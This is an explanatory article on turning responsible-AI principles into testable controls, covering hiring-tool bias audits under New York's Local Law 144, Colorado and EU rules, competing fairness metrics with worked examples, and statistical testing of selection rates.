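# Putting responsible-AI principles into practice: bias testing, documentation, secure evaluation and human review

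## What the principles say and what counts as a control

Responsible AI is a loose name for the effort to build and use artificial intelligence in ways that respect the people it affects. The systems that raise the most concern help make decisions about people, such as software that ranks job applications, models that score welfare claims for the risk of fraud, and programs that pick out patients for extra care. Governments, companies and professional bodies have published many sets of principles for such systems and their makers, and the words fairness, transparency and accountability appear in most of them. These principles set out aims, but they do not specify who has to do what, by when, or what happens if nobody does it.

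### Where the principles came from

The best-known set comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), through which 38 mostly wealthy countries co-ordinate economic policy. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, adopted on 22 May 2019, was the first AI standard agreed between governments. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. The OECD's council revised the text in 2023 and again in 2024, when the OECD counted 47 adherents, including the EU. The Recommendation's five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. OECD Recommendations are not legally binding, but governments that adhere to them make a political commitment to do their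 best to follow them.

The OECD was one of many organisations to publish AI principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched for ethical guidelines on AI and found 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, while no African or South American country had issued one of its own. The number has since grown, and Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, cite a count of over 160 sets of principles.

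No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Responsibility, which the researchers grouped with accountability, appeared in 60. Jobin and colleagues found that issuers often meant different things by the same principle. Some used fairness to mean removing bias from data, while others meant a right to appeal, a diverse workforce or a share in the benefits of AI. To make systems transparent, data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Issuers rarely defined responsibility or accountability. They variously named developers, designers, "institutions" or "industry" as the responsible party, and disagreed over whether an AI system could itself be held accountable.

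Company vocabulary also varies. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between 2015 and 2025. Only 16 used "ethics" or a related word, whereas "safe" and its variants occurred 687 times in 2024 alone. Counting shared words is therefore a poor way to find out what anyone has committed to do.

### Fairness, transparency and accountability in plain words

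Fairness here mainly means that people do not get worse treatment or worse results because of traits such as race or sex. The law forbids discrimination on these traits, and people who share one of them form a protected group. Discrimination can be deliberate, as when an employer tells its screening software to mark down women. It can also come from a neutral rule with unequal effects, such as marking down every applicant with a gap of more than a year in their work history. That rule will screen out more women than men wherever women more often stop work to raise children. American lawyers call the first kind disparate treatment and the second disparate impact; European law draws roughly the same line between direct and indirect discrimination. A neutral rule with unequal effects can also be unlawful, unless the employer can justify it by the needs of the job.

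The neutral rule is the harder problem for AI. Software trained on past hiring decisions can pick up a pattern like the employment gap without anyone having chosen it. The developer may have good intentions, and asking about them will not reveal the pattern, so someone has to count which applicants get through.

Transparency means that people can find out that a system is in use, broadly how it works, and why it produced a particular result. The OECD text adds that people harmed by an output should have enough information to challenge it. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must answer for what a system does and put problems right. The OECD connects this with traceability, which means keeping a record of datasets, processes and decisions so that somebody can later reconstruct what happened.

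The OECD asks for safeguards, information and traceability that are "appropriate to the context" and consistent with the state of the art. That wording suits a text that has to cover both chatbots and surgical robots in dozens of countries, but an engineer cannot test a product against it. Jobin and colleagues concluded that the guidelines they had collected did not fully match principles with actionable requirements. How far practice has since caught up is disputed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, describes responsible AI as a matter of practitioners' everyday decisions and trade-offs, not of principles alone.

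### From a principle to a control

A control is a step that a named person must carry out, that leaves evidence, and that can change or stop a system. Many worthwhile activities don't meet this definition. A training course on bias leaves an attendance list but cannot change or stop a system. An engineer who runs a quick check before a release and fixes the problems it finds does change the system, but leaves no evidence for others to examine and may skip the check next time.

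To get from a principle to a control, an organisation has to supply six more things:

- a requirement, meaning a statement specific enough that it could turn out to be false;
- a measurement, meaning a procedure for finding out whether it is false, on specified data;
- a threshold, meaning the result that will count as failure;
- a named owner, who has to see that the measurement happens and has the power to act on it;
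- a record that lets an outsider check what the owner did;
- a consequence for the system when the result is a failure, or when nobody ran the test.

An employer might say that its hiring tool, which reads CVs and recommends some applicants for interview, "treats applicants fairly." This statement is a principle, and almost nothing could show it to be false, because "fairly" could mean that the tool never sees an applicant's sex, that the best candidates get through, or that people can appeal.

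A requirement narrows the principle to something the employer can measure: the tool must not recommend any group defined by sex or ethnicity at a much lower rate than another. This is only one reading of fairness, aimed at neutral rules with unequal effects, and other readings would lead to other tests. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool recommends. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. In a worked example from the rules under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which governs automated hiring tools, the tool selected 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%), so the impact ratio for women is 47.0 / 48.0, or 0.98.

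The employer still has to define "much lower" as a number. A long-standing American rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Women as a whole are comfortably above that threshold, but the result changes when the example divides the same 2,571 applicants by both sex and ethnicity. The tool selected 215 of 412 white men (52.2%) and 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women (41.2%), which gives a ratio of 0.79 and fails the rule. If it had selected one more of those 17 women, the ratio would have been 0.90. The employer therefore also needs a rule for small groups, and ought to write it before seeing the figures, because afterwards it will be tempting to pick whichever version produces a pass. The city's rules let an auditor leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. These 17 women make up 0.7%.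 An auditor who leaves them out must still publish the reason, their number and their selection rate.

The employer now has a test, but the sentence on its website is still only a promise, because nobody has to run the test and the employer can ignore a bad result. Suppose it makes the head of recruitment responsible for testing the tool every year and after every new version, with authority to switch it off. Each test is recorded in a dated report that gives the version, the source of the data, the counts for every group and the number of people missing from the calculation. (In the city's example, the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or ethnicity was unknown.) If a ratio is below 0.8, the employer must stop using the tool for that job until the head of recruitment has signed either a correction or a written justification. This last requirement turns the promise into a control, because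 without it the employer could document that it had broken its promise and do nothing about it.

Local Law 144 forbids an employer to use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Penalties run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law therefore provides a measurement, a record and an owner, but neither the law nor the rules set a ratio that a tool must reach. A second worked example compares the share of each group that scores above the median on a tool that rates applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women did so, against 12 of 16 Hispanic men, for a ratio of 0.33. An employer that published this figure on time would have met its audit duty and could keep using the tool, because the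 penalties are for a missing audit or notice, not for a low ratio. Other discrimination law still applies, so a rejected applicant could sue or the city's human rights commission could take action, and the published figures might help them.

### Developers, deployers, auditors and regulators

The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system, and the deployer is the one that uses it to make or support decisions. (The EU's AI Act uses the word "provider" for roughly the same role as developer.) In hiring, the developer is typically a software vendor and the deployer an employer, though a large company may be both. Neither side has everything needed for a test. The vendor knows what data went into the model but may never see who applies for a given job, while the employer has the applicants and the outcomes but often cannot look inside the tool.

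Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* divides the duties between developers and deployers. Developers must give deployers a statement of intended uses and known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. Deployers must tell people that a tool is in use and, within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, explain what part the tool played. Both must keep records for at least three years.

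An auditor is someone who did not build a system and who examines it, or the controls around it, against stated criteria. Independence needs its own definition. New York City does not count auditors as independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. The city does not require the auditor to gather the data, and in the worked example about interviews, the vendor supplies it.

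In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If a violation looks curable, the developer or deployer normally gets 60 days to fix it before the attorney general acts. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. That is very little for a law that covers hiring, lending, housing, insurance, education, health care and public benefits, and it suggests that legislators expect most compliance to happen without checks by the attorney general.

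### The laws that recur

Four laws come up repeatedly. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018, governs the use of personal data and restricts fully automated decisions. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 1 January 2023, requires the yearly bias audits described above. Colorado's SB 26-189 will apply to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

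The New York and Colorado laws differ in how much a tool must influence a decision before they apply. New York's law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that treats the score as one of several equally weighted factors is not covered. Colorado's law requires much less, only that the output be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome.

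The AI Act sets rules according to how a system is used, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices at the highest level, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, and sets no rules for the lowest level, which covers most systems. High-risk systems are lawful but must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. A system can count as high-risk because its use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III, which includes CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring. It can also count as high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates and Annex I covers.

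The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. On 27 July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for Annex I products. This was partly because the technical standards were not ready. The Act's requirements are broad, and the EU was counting on standards to spell out how a company could show that it met them. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Until December 2027, an employer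 in the EU that uses software to sort CVs has to comply with data protection and discrimination law, but not with the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

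## Turning fairness into something that can be tested

An employer that wants to test whether its CV-sorting software is fair must first express fairness as a number. Social scientists have long faced the same problem with ideas such as intelligence, democracy and social class, which nobody can observe directly. They call the step from idea to number operationalisation, and they have developed ways to check whether the number reflects the idea.

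### Fairness as a measurement problem

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied these methods to software that makes decisions about people. It begins with height, because even measuring height involves choices, such as whether to include shoes. Standing height is also the wrong measure for fitting a kitchen around a person who uses a wheelchair. Social class is much harder to measure. A researcher who uses income as a proxy for class will place a wealthy artist with a low income far too low. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms in the literature on unfair algorithms come from such mismatches between a proxy and the idea it stands for.

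Even a small mismatch can do damage. Software for the British benefit Universal Credit measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in a one-month window that began when the person claimed. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in a month, and would then receive too little benefit.

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into four levels: a broad idea with many meanings, an explicit definition chosen for the purpose, an instrument for measuring, and the measurements themselves. The definition includes indicators, the observable things to count. In the earlier hiring example, the broad idea was fair treatment and the definition was similar selection rates across groups. The instrument was the auditor's count of applicants,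 and the measurement was the ratio of 0.98 for women.

Wallach and colleagues work through a harder case, text in which a chatbot demeans social groups. A tester might choose three groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and define demeaning text by patterns of language, such as likening a group to animals or to a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, and trained annotators count how often it occurs. People with disabilities might read the definition and object that it leaves out calling them "inspirational", an omission they would struggle to challenge if they had only a scoring program to examine. Wallach and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers often go from the broad idea to the measurement instrument without writing a definition, which gives outsiders no chance to object.

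Once there is a measure, someone has to check it. Reliability means that the same input gives about the same result each time. One New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness and 96 the following year, and it is hard to believe that his teaching had changed that much. Validity means that the number measures what its users think it measures. Jacobs and Wallach break it into seven questions:

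- Face validity: do the results look plausible?
- Content validity: does the measure cover the whole idea and nothing else? A tool that counts arrests as reoffending includes false arrests and misses every crime that led to no arrest.
- Convergent validity: does it agree with other measures that have already proved sound? Another teacher got a low score from a similar model despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents.
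- Discriminant validity: does it move with something it should not be measuring?
- Predictive validity: does it predict related facts that did not go into it?
- Hypothesis validity: does it bear out what researchers already know about the subject?
- Consequential validity: what happens once people act on the numbers? Scores based on pupils' test results encouraged teachers to teach to the test.

None of these has a pass mark, and validity in one setting does not establish validity in another. Hiring tools need the same scrutiny. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of software that measures "employee quality" by past salary, and so treats existing pay gaps between men and women as differences in quality.

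### The health-care model that predicted cost

An instructive case of a bad proxy comes from American health care. Many US health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to find those patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product, which gave each patient a risk score. It automatically marked patients in the top 3% for enrolment and prompted the doctors of those from the 55th to the 96th percentile to consider it.

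The programmes were meant for the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Black patients had less access to care than white patients, so the health system spent less on them when they were equally ill. The predictions reflected this difference even though the model did not use race as an input. The rest of the industry also predicted cost, which seemed reasonable because insurers already record it, sick people tend to be expensive, and the programmes aimed partly to save money.

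At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses on average, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. A count of illnesses is an imperfect measure because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared test results, including blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function. They found signs of the same gap.

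They then estimated how many patients the software had passed over. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those receiving extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The difference was smaller, though still large, when the researchers trained their own models. They built three in the same way on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. Predicting flare-ups instead of total cost modestly reduced the highest-risk group's share of all spending, from 16.5% to 12.1%, and raised its share of all active chronic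 conditions from 10.5% to 14.8%.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a mixture of health and cost instead, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

An auditor could easily have missed all this, because comparing the scores with patients' later costs would have tested the model against the same faulty proxy. The model could pass that test for both races while still under-serving one of them. Most well-known fairness metrics have this weakness because they compare predictions with outcomes.

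### Four definitions and the moral claim behind each

*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) uses a simple example to compare definitions of fairness. An employer receives applications from 100 people in blue shoes and 100 in red shoes, and a tool recommends some of them for interview. Of the applicants, 50 in blue shoes and 20 in red shoes are qualified, a gap that may reflect past discrimination against people in red shoes. A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly have the outcome in question. Here the outcome is being qualified, so the base rate is 0.5 for the blue-shoe group and 0.2 for the red-shoe group.

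**Demographic parity** holds when the tool recommends the same share of each group, such as 30 blue-shoe and 30 red-shoe applicants. In symbols, P(recommended | group) is equal across groups. The moral argument for it is that opportunities should reach groups in equal proportion, either because the groups don't really differ or because an employer should not pass on the effects of past injustice. The four-fifths rule is a loose version of it. The definition ignores who is qualified, which protects it from bad outcome data. Its main difficulty is that it can require a tool to recommend unqualified people while passing over qualified ones. In this example, at least 10 of the 30 recommended red-shoe applicants must be unqualified, while at least 20 qualified blue-shoe applicants miss out. A perfect tool, recommending exactly the 50 blue-shoe and 20 red-shoe applicants who are qualified, would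 not satisfy demographic parity.

**Equal opportunity** holds when P(recommended | qualified, group), the true positive rate (TPR), is the same for each group. At a TPR of 80%, the tool recommends 40 of the 50 qualified blue-shoe applicants and 16 of the 20 qualified red-shoe applicants. The criterion covers only qualified applicants, on the view that people who merit a chance should be equally likely to get it.

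**Equalised odds** adds a second condition, that the false positive rate (FPR), P(recommended | unqualified, group), must also be equal across groups. It rests on the claim that no group should bear more than its share of the tool's mistakes. In hiring, a false positive gives someone an interview they did not merit, which few people would call a harm to that person. The case for equalising the FPR is much stronger in fraud investigations and bail decisions, where a false positive falls on someone who did nothing wrong.

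**Calibration** holds when, for every score s, P(qualified | score = s, group) is the same for each group. Equal scores are then equally good evidence, so a recruiter has no reason to read the same score differently depending on the applicant's group. A stricter version requires the score to be a true probability, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified in every group. For a tool that gives only a yes or no, the corresponding condition is predictive parity, which requires the probability that a recommended applicant is qualified, called the positive predictive value (PPV), to be the same for every group. When a cut-off is applied to calibrated scores, the result can still fail predictive parity, because two groups may have different spreads of scores above the cut-off.

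Equal opportunity, equalised odds and calibration all assume we know who is "qualified". But the data usually record whom managers hired or how supervisors rated them, and those judgements may carry the bias the test is meant to detect. A tool can satisfy any of these definitions exactly and still reproduce that bias.

All four definitions compare groups. Individual fairness, which comes from a different tradition, requires treating similar people similarly. This guards against a tool that gets its group averages right while treating particular people badly. But it needs a measure of how similar two applicants are, and Jacobs and Wallach point out that similarity is as contested as fairness. People may disagree, for example, about whether a career break makes two otherwise identical CVs different, which is the sort of question the metric was supposed to settle.

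### Why a tool cannot satisfy them all

The conflict between these definitions became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants rated high risk reoffended at about the same rate. Both claims were accurate, but ProPublica was asking for equal error rates and Northpointe for predictive parity.

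Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that COMPAS could not have met both demands. Her argument rests on an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction, where p is the base rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate (TPR) but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. In a group where a share p is qualified, correct recommendations make up p × TPR of the group. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong recommendations for each correct one, so wrong recommendations make up p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV of the group. Dividing this by the unqualified share, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate, which therefore depends on the base rate p.

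Suppose that the hiring tool finds 80% of qualified applicants in each group, and that 80% of those it recommends in each group are qualified:

| | Blue shoes | Red shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Recommended | 50 | 20 |
| Recommended and qualified | 40 | 16 |
| Recommended but unqualified | 10 | 4 |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
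| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

The tool satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity. It fails equalised odds, because an unqualified applicant in blue shoes is four times as likely to get an interview as one in red shoes. It also fails demographic parity, selecting 50% of applicants in blue shoes and 20% of those in red, although nobody built a preference for blue shoes into the tool.

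Chouldechova used records for 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, and with PPV and TPR equal across the two groups, the equation gives a false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the gap that ProPublica found. COMPAS also correctly flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants, which raises the ratio further.

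This does not show that COMPAS is fair. "Reoffended" here means that the police arrested the person again, and if they arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. The equation holds for any base rates, so it cannot show whether these are accurate.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores. They required a score to be calibrated and to have the same average in both groups for qualified people, a, and for unqualified people, b. These three conditions conflict when base rates differ. If a score is calibrated, each group's overall average must equal its base rate p, so p = p × a + (1 − p) × b. Rearranged, this gives p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a). Since a and b are the same for both groups, p must be too. The only exception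 is a perfect score, where a is 1 and b is 0.

### The ways out and what they cost

Either perfect prediction or equal base rates would remove the conflict. Nobody can predict job performance or crime perfectly. Base rates may converge as schooling, policing or access to care becomes more equal, but a company testing software today has to work with current rates. The company can sometimes change what the software predicts, as the health-care researchers did. A better target may bring the base rates closer together, but choosing a target for that reason would be gaming the test.

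Approximate equality may be enough when groups have similar base rates. If the base rates were 0.5 and 0.45 instead of 0.5 and 0.2, the same tool would have false positive rates of 20% and 16.4%, a difference many people would accept. When base rates are far apart, as in the shoe example, the test would have to allow such a large gap that it would catch very little.

Otherwise, an employer has to choose between equalised odds and predictive parity. If it chose equalised odds, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, the tool would recommend 16 qualified and 16 unqualified applicants in red shoes. A recommendation would then be right 80% of the time for blue shoes and 50% for red, and recruiters who noticed might start to discount recommendations for people in red shoes. If the employer instead kept predictive parity at 80% and held both false positive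 rates at 5%, the tool would still find 80% of qualified applicants in red shoes but only 20% of those in blue shoes, passing over 40 of the 50.

Tuning a tool to hit such targets often means setting a different cut-off for each group. This also creates a legal problem, because it is the plainest form of disparate treatment.

The last option is to change what follows from the prediction. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants longer sentences than low-risk ones. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference in average sentence between two groups equals the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the long and short sentences. If the gap is 15 percentage points and the long sentence is 12 months longer than the short one, the worse-off group's sentences are 1.8 months longer on average. If the long sentence is only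 two months longer, the difference falls to 0.3 months. If a high score brings help instead of punishment, a false positive may even benefit the person. The drawback is that a tool with little effect on how people are treated also does less of what its buyer wanted. I think this may be the most neglected option, because metrics assess only the tool and this remedy changes how its predictions are used.

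### Who chooses the metric

Jacobs and Wallach conclude that most disputes over fairness metrics are about values. The choice between equal error rates and equally reliable scores determines who is harmed by mistakes. When engineers make this choice while writing a test, the people who will be harmed rarely learn that there was an alternative.

A company that picks no fairness metric is still making a choice about fairness. In October 2025 France's equalities regulator found that Facebook's system for delivering job advertisements discriminated by sex. An investigation by the campaign group Global Witness had found that women made up 93% of the people who saw an advertisement for preschool teachers in France and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Facebook's owner, Meta, replied that its algorithms aim to reach the people most likely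 to be interested, which Napolitano notes is itself a view of what is fair.

For high-risk systems in the EU, the answer may come from prEN 18283, a draft technical standard meant to support the AI Act's requirements on data and bias. It opened for public comment in October 2026, and DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, lists it as a draft dated November 2026. Following it does not yet give a company a legal presumption of compliance, which begins only when the EU's Official Journal cites the finished standard.

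According to Napolitano, the draft requires a provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination listed in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, the provider must choose a metric, justify it, and set the error it will tolerate before it runs any test. It records these decisions in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. The provider has the burden of showing, through its tests, that the system is acceptable. It must test the data and the system's output, but testing what happens to people afterwards is only recommended. The health-care case suggests that this is a serious gap, because the harm there became visible only when researchers looked at how ill the patients were.

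The draft acknowledges that no system can do best on every metric, and it lets the provider choose among them. Napolitano objects that the people affected will not see that choice. The bias profile passes between companies and authorities, and a rejected applicant has no right to know in advance which definition of fairness the provider used or how much error it thought acceptable. Most providers of high-risk systems in employment, credit, education and welfare will also assess their own compliance, with no outside audit before release. DIN's summary of the draft's scope gives the objection some support, because it includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer".

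There is still a good case for leaving the metric open. A hiring tool, a fraud model and a hospital triage score make different kinds of mistakes, and it is mathematically impossible for one test to suit them all. Standards bodies are also poorly placed to pick one. According to *Standardised bias*, an article on their role under the AI Act, they arguably lack the legitimacy to settle moral questions that legislators left open, and agreement among groups with opposing interests may be impossible. A companion draft on risk management is similarly restrained; the British standards body BSI says it makes providers set criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

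These arguments count against a standards committee choosing one metric for everybody, but they are a much weaker defence of letting the company that sells the tool choose privately. A sector regulator could set the metric for lending or recruitment, and an elected body can debate it openly, as a city such as Amsterdam could when it needed one for a welfare-fraud model. Publishing the bias profile would be simpler still, and would leave the choice of metric as open as it is now. Fixing tolerances before testing is a real gain because it makes it harder to hunt for a metric that the system happens to pass, but an authority would still have to catch a provider that ran its tests privately and wrote the profile afterwards.

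The public comment period is a chance to press for such changes, and it may be the last. To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that they could publish key AI standards without a final formal vote if the vote at the comment stage is positive, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). Anyone with a stake in the matter can comment if their country belongs to the European standards bodies, even if they don't belong to a national standards organisation, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains. On 27 November 2026, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, had called on the Commission to make the drafting of these standards more open.

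## Testing systems that select or score people

Even after an employer chooses a fairness metric, the same tool can pass or fail depending on how the tester groups applicants and handles missing data. A bias evaluation protocol is a fixed procedure for measuring whether a system treats groups differently. It specifies in advance which decision to study, which cases to count together, whom to compare, what to calculate, and what result counts as a failure.

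### Settling what to count

The test protocol has to start with the decision that the system informs. If a tool scores CVs and recruiters interview only the top 20 applicants, testers should examine who reaches the top 20, because the score affects applicants only by determining who gets an interview.

The protocol must also define which outcome is favorable. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 bias audits published under New York City's Local Law 144. For two of the tools, a plagiarism detector and an image-analysis system, being selected counted against the applicant. Suppose a detector flags 4% of one group and 2% of another. Members of the first group are twice as likely to face an accusation, but the shares not flagged are 96% and 98%, a ratio of 0.98, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. When the harmful outcome is rare and serious,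 as with fraud flags, the tester should compare how often each group receives it.

The tester then chooses the unit of analysis, which is the pool of cases to analyze together. It could be a single job, all the jobs at one employer, or everyone assessed with a vendor's tool at any company. A larger pool gives more stable figures, but averaging across it can hide a problem in one job.

Local Law 144 requires comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit made only these comparisons, although discrimination by age, disability and pregnancy is also a long-standing concern in hiring. To make any comparison, testers need to know who belongs to which group. They usually rely on applicants to volunteer this information on a form, and many do not. Testers can instead infer race from names and addresses, which fills the gaps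 but puts some people in the wrong group.

### Rates, ratios and chance

Take a group g with n_g applicants, of whom the tool selects k_g. In symbols, its selection rate and impact ratio are:

selection rate: s_g = k_g / n_g

impact ratio: r_g = s_g / s_h

where h is the group with the highest selection rate. A low ratio may be bad luck, especially when few people applied, so testers add a two-proportion z-test. It compares the gap between two selection rates with the gap that chance would usually produce if the tool had the same underlying rate for both groups:

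p̂ = (k_g + k_h) / (n_g + n_h)

z = (s_g − s_h) / √[ p̂ (1 − p̂) (1/n_g + 1/n_h) ]

Here p̂ is the selection rate of the two groups combined. By convention, a z below −1.96 or above 1.96 is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 5% of the time.

The impact ratio and the z-test can lead to different conclusions. In the City of New York's worked example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%). The impact ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule, but z is −2.6, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. For the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, the ratio is 0.79, which fails the rule, but z is only −0.9, so chance could explain the gap. Some testers report adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and z is significant. That standard avoids false alarms about tiny groups,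 but it also leaves the gap between Black and white applicants unreported.

Testing many jobs also produces false positives. If an auditor tests 100 jobs at the 5% level and the tool is fair in every one, about five will look significant by chance. The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The auditor calculates each job's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, and sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. The auditor then compares the smallest with a limit of 0.05 × 1/m, the second with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on. The largest p-value at or below its limit counts as significant, as do all smaller ones.

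If the p-values for five jobs are 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.20, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first three results count as significant. The fourth does not, though it would have if that job had been tested alone. On average, no more than about 5% of the results that count as significant should be false alarms.

### The standing of the 0.8 threshold

The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies issued in 1978. Under the guidelines, smaller differences could also count as adverse impact if they were significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The threshold was never a legal definition of discrimination, a point Watkins and Chen make in the title of their 2022 paper, *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*.

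The guidelines are now losing their official backing. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal job discrimination law, and in an opinion of 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told it that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of that law. In its announcement, *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, the department objected that employers could be liable for unequal results whatever their likely intent, and that this pressured them to discriminate by race. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) by SHRM, the human-resources association. The EEOC had planned for the change to take effect in January 2027 and not to affect other agencies' use of the guidelines, according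 to the National Law Review.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an agency cannot repeal a statute. Employers can therefore still face claims over unequal results, but they are losing the EEOC's guidance on which results would concern it.

New York City's Local Law 144 has its own formulas and sets no pass mark, so audits under it can continue. They may need a new list of groups, however. The law takes its categories from a form on which large employers report their workers' race and sex each year, and the EEOC voted on 8 December to end that requirement (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026).

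### New York's rules for scores and data

For a tool that picks people, the city requires the selection rates and impact ratios described above. If the tool sorts people into types, such as leadership styles, the auditor repeats the calculation for each type. For tools that only give a score, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample.

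An earlier draft compared average scores. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* that neither the draft nor the later version can reliably detect bias, because both ignore differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They show this with theoretical examples and data from a real recruitment tool.

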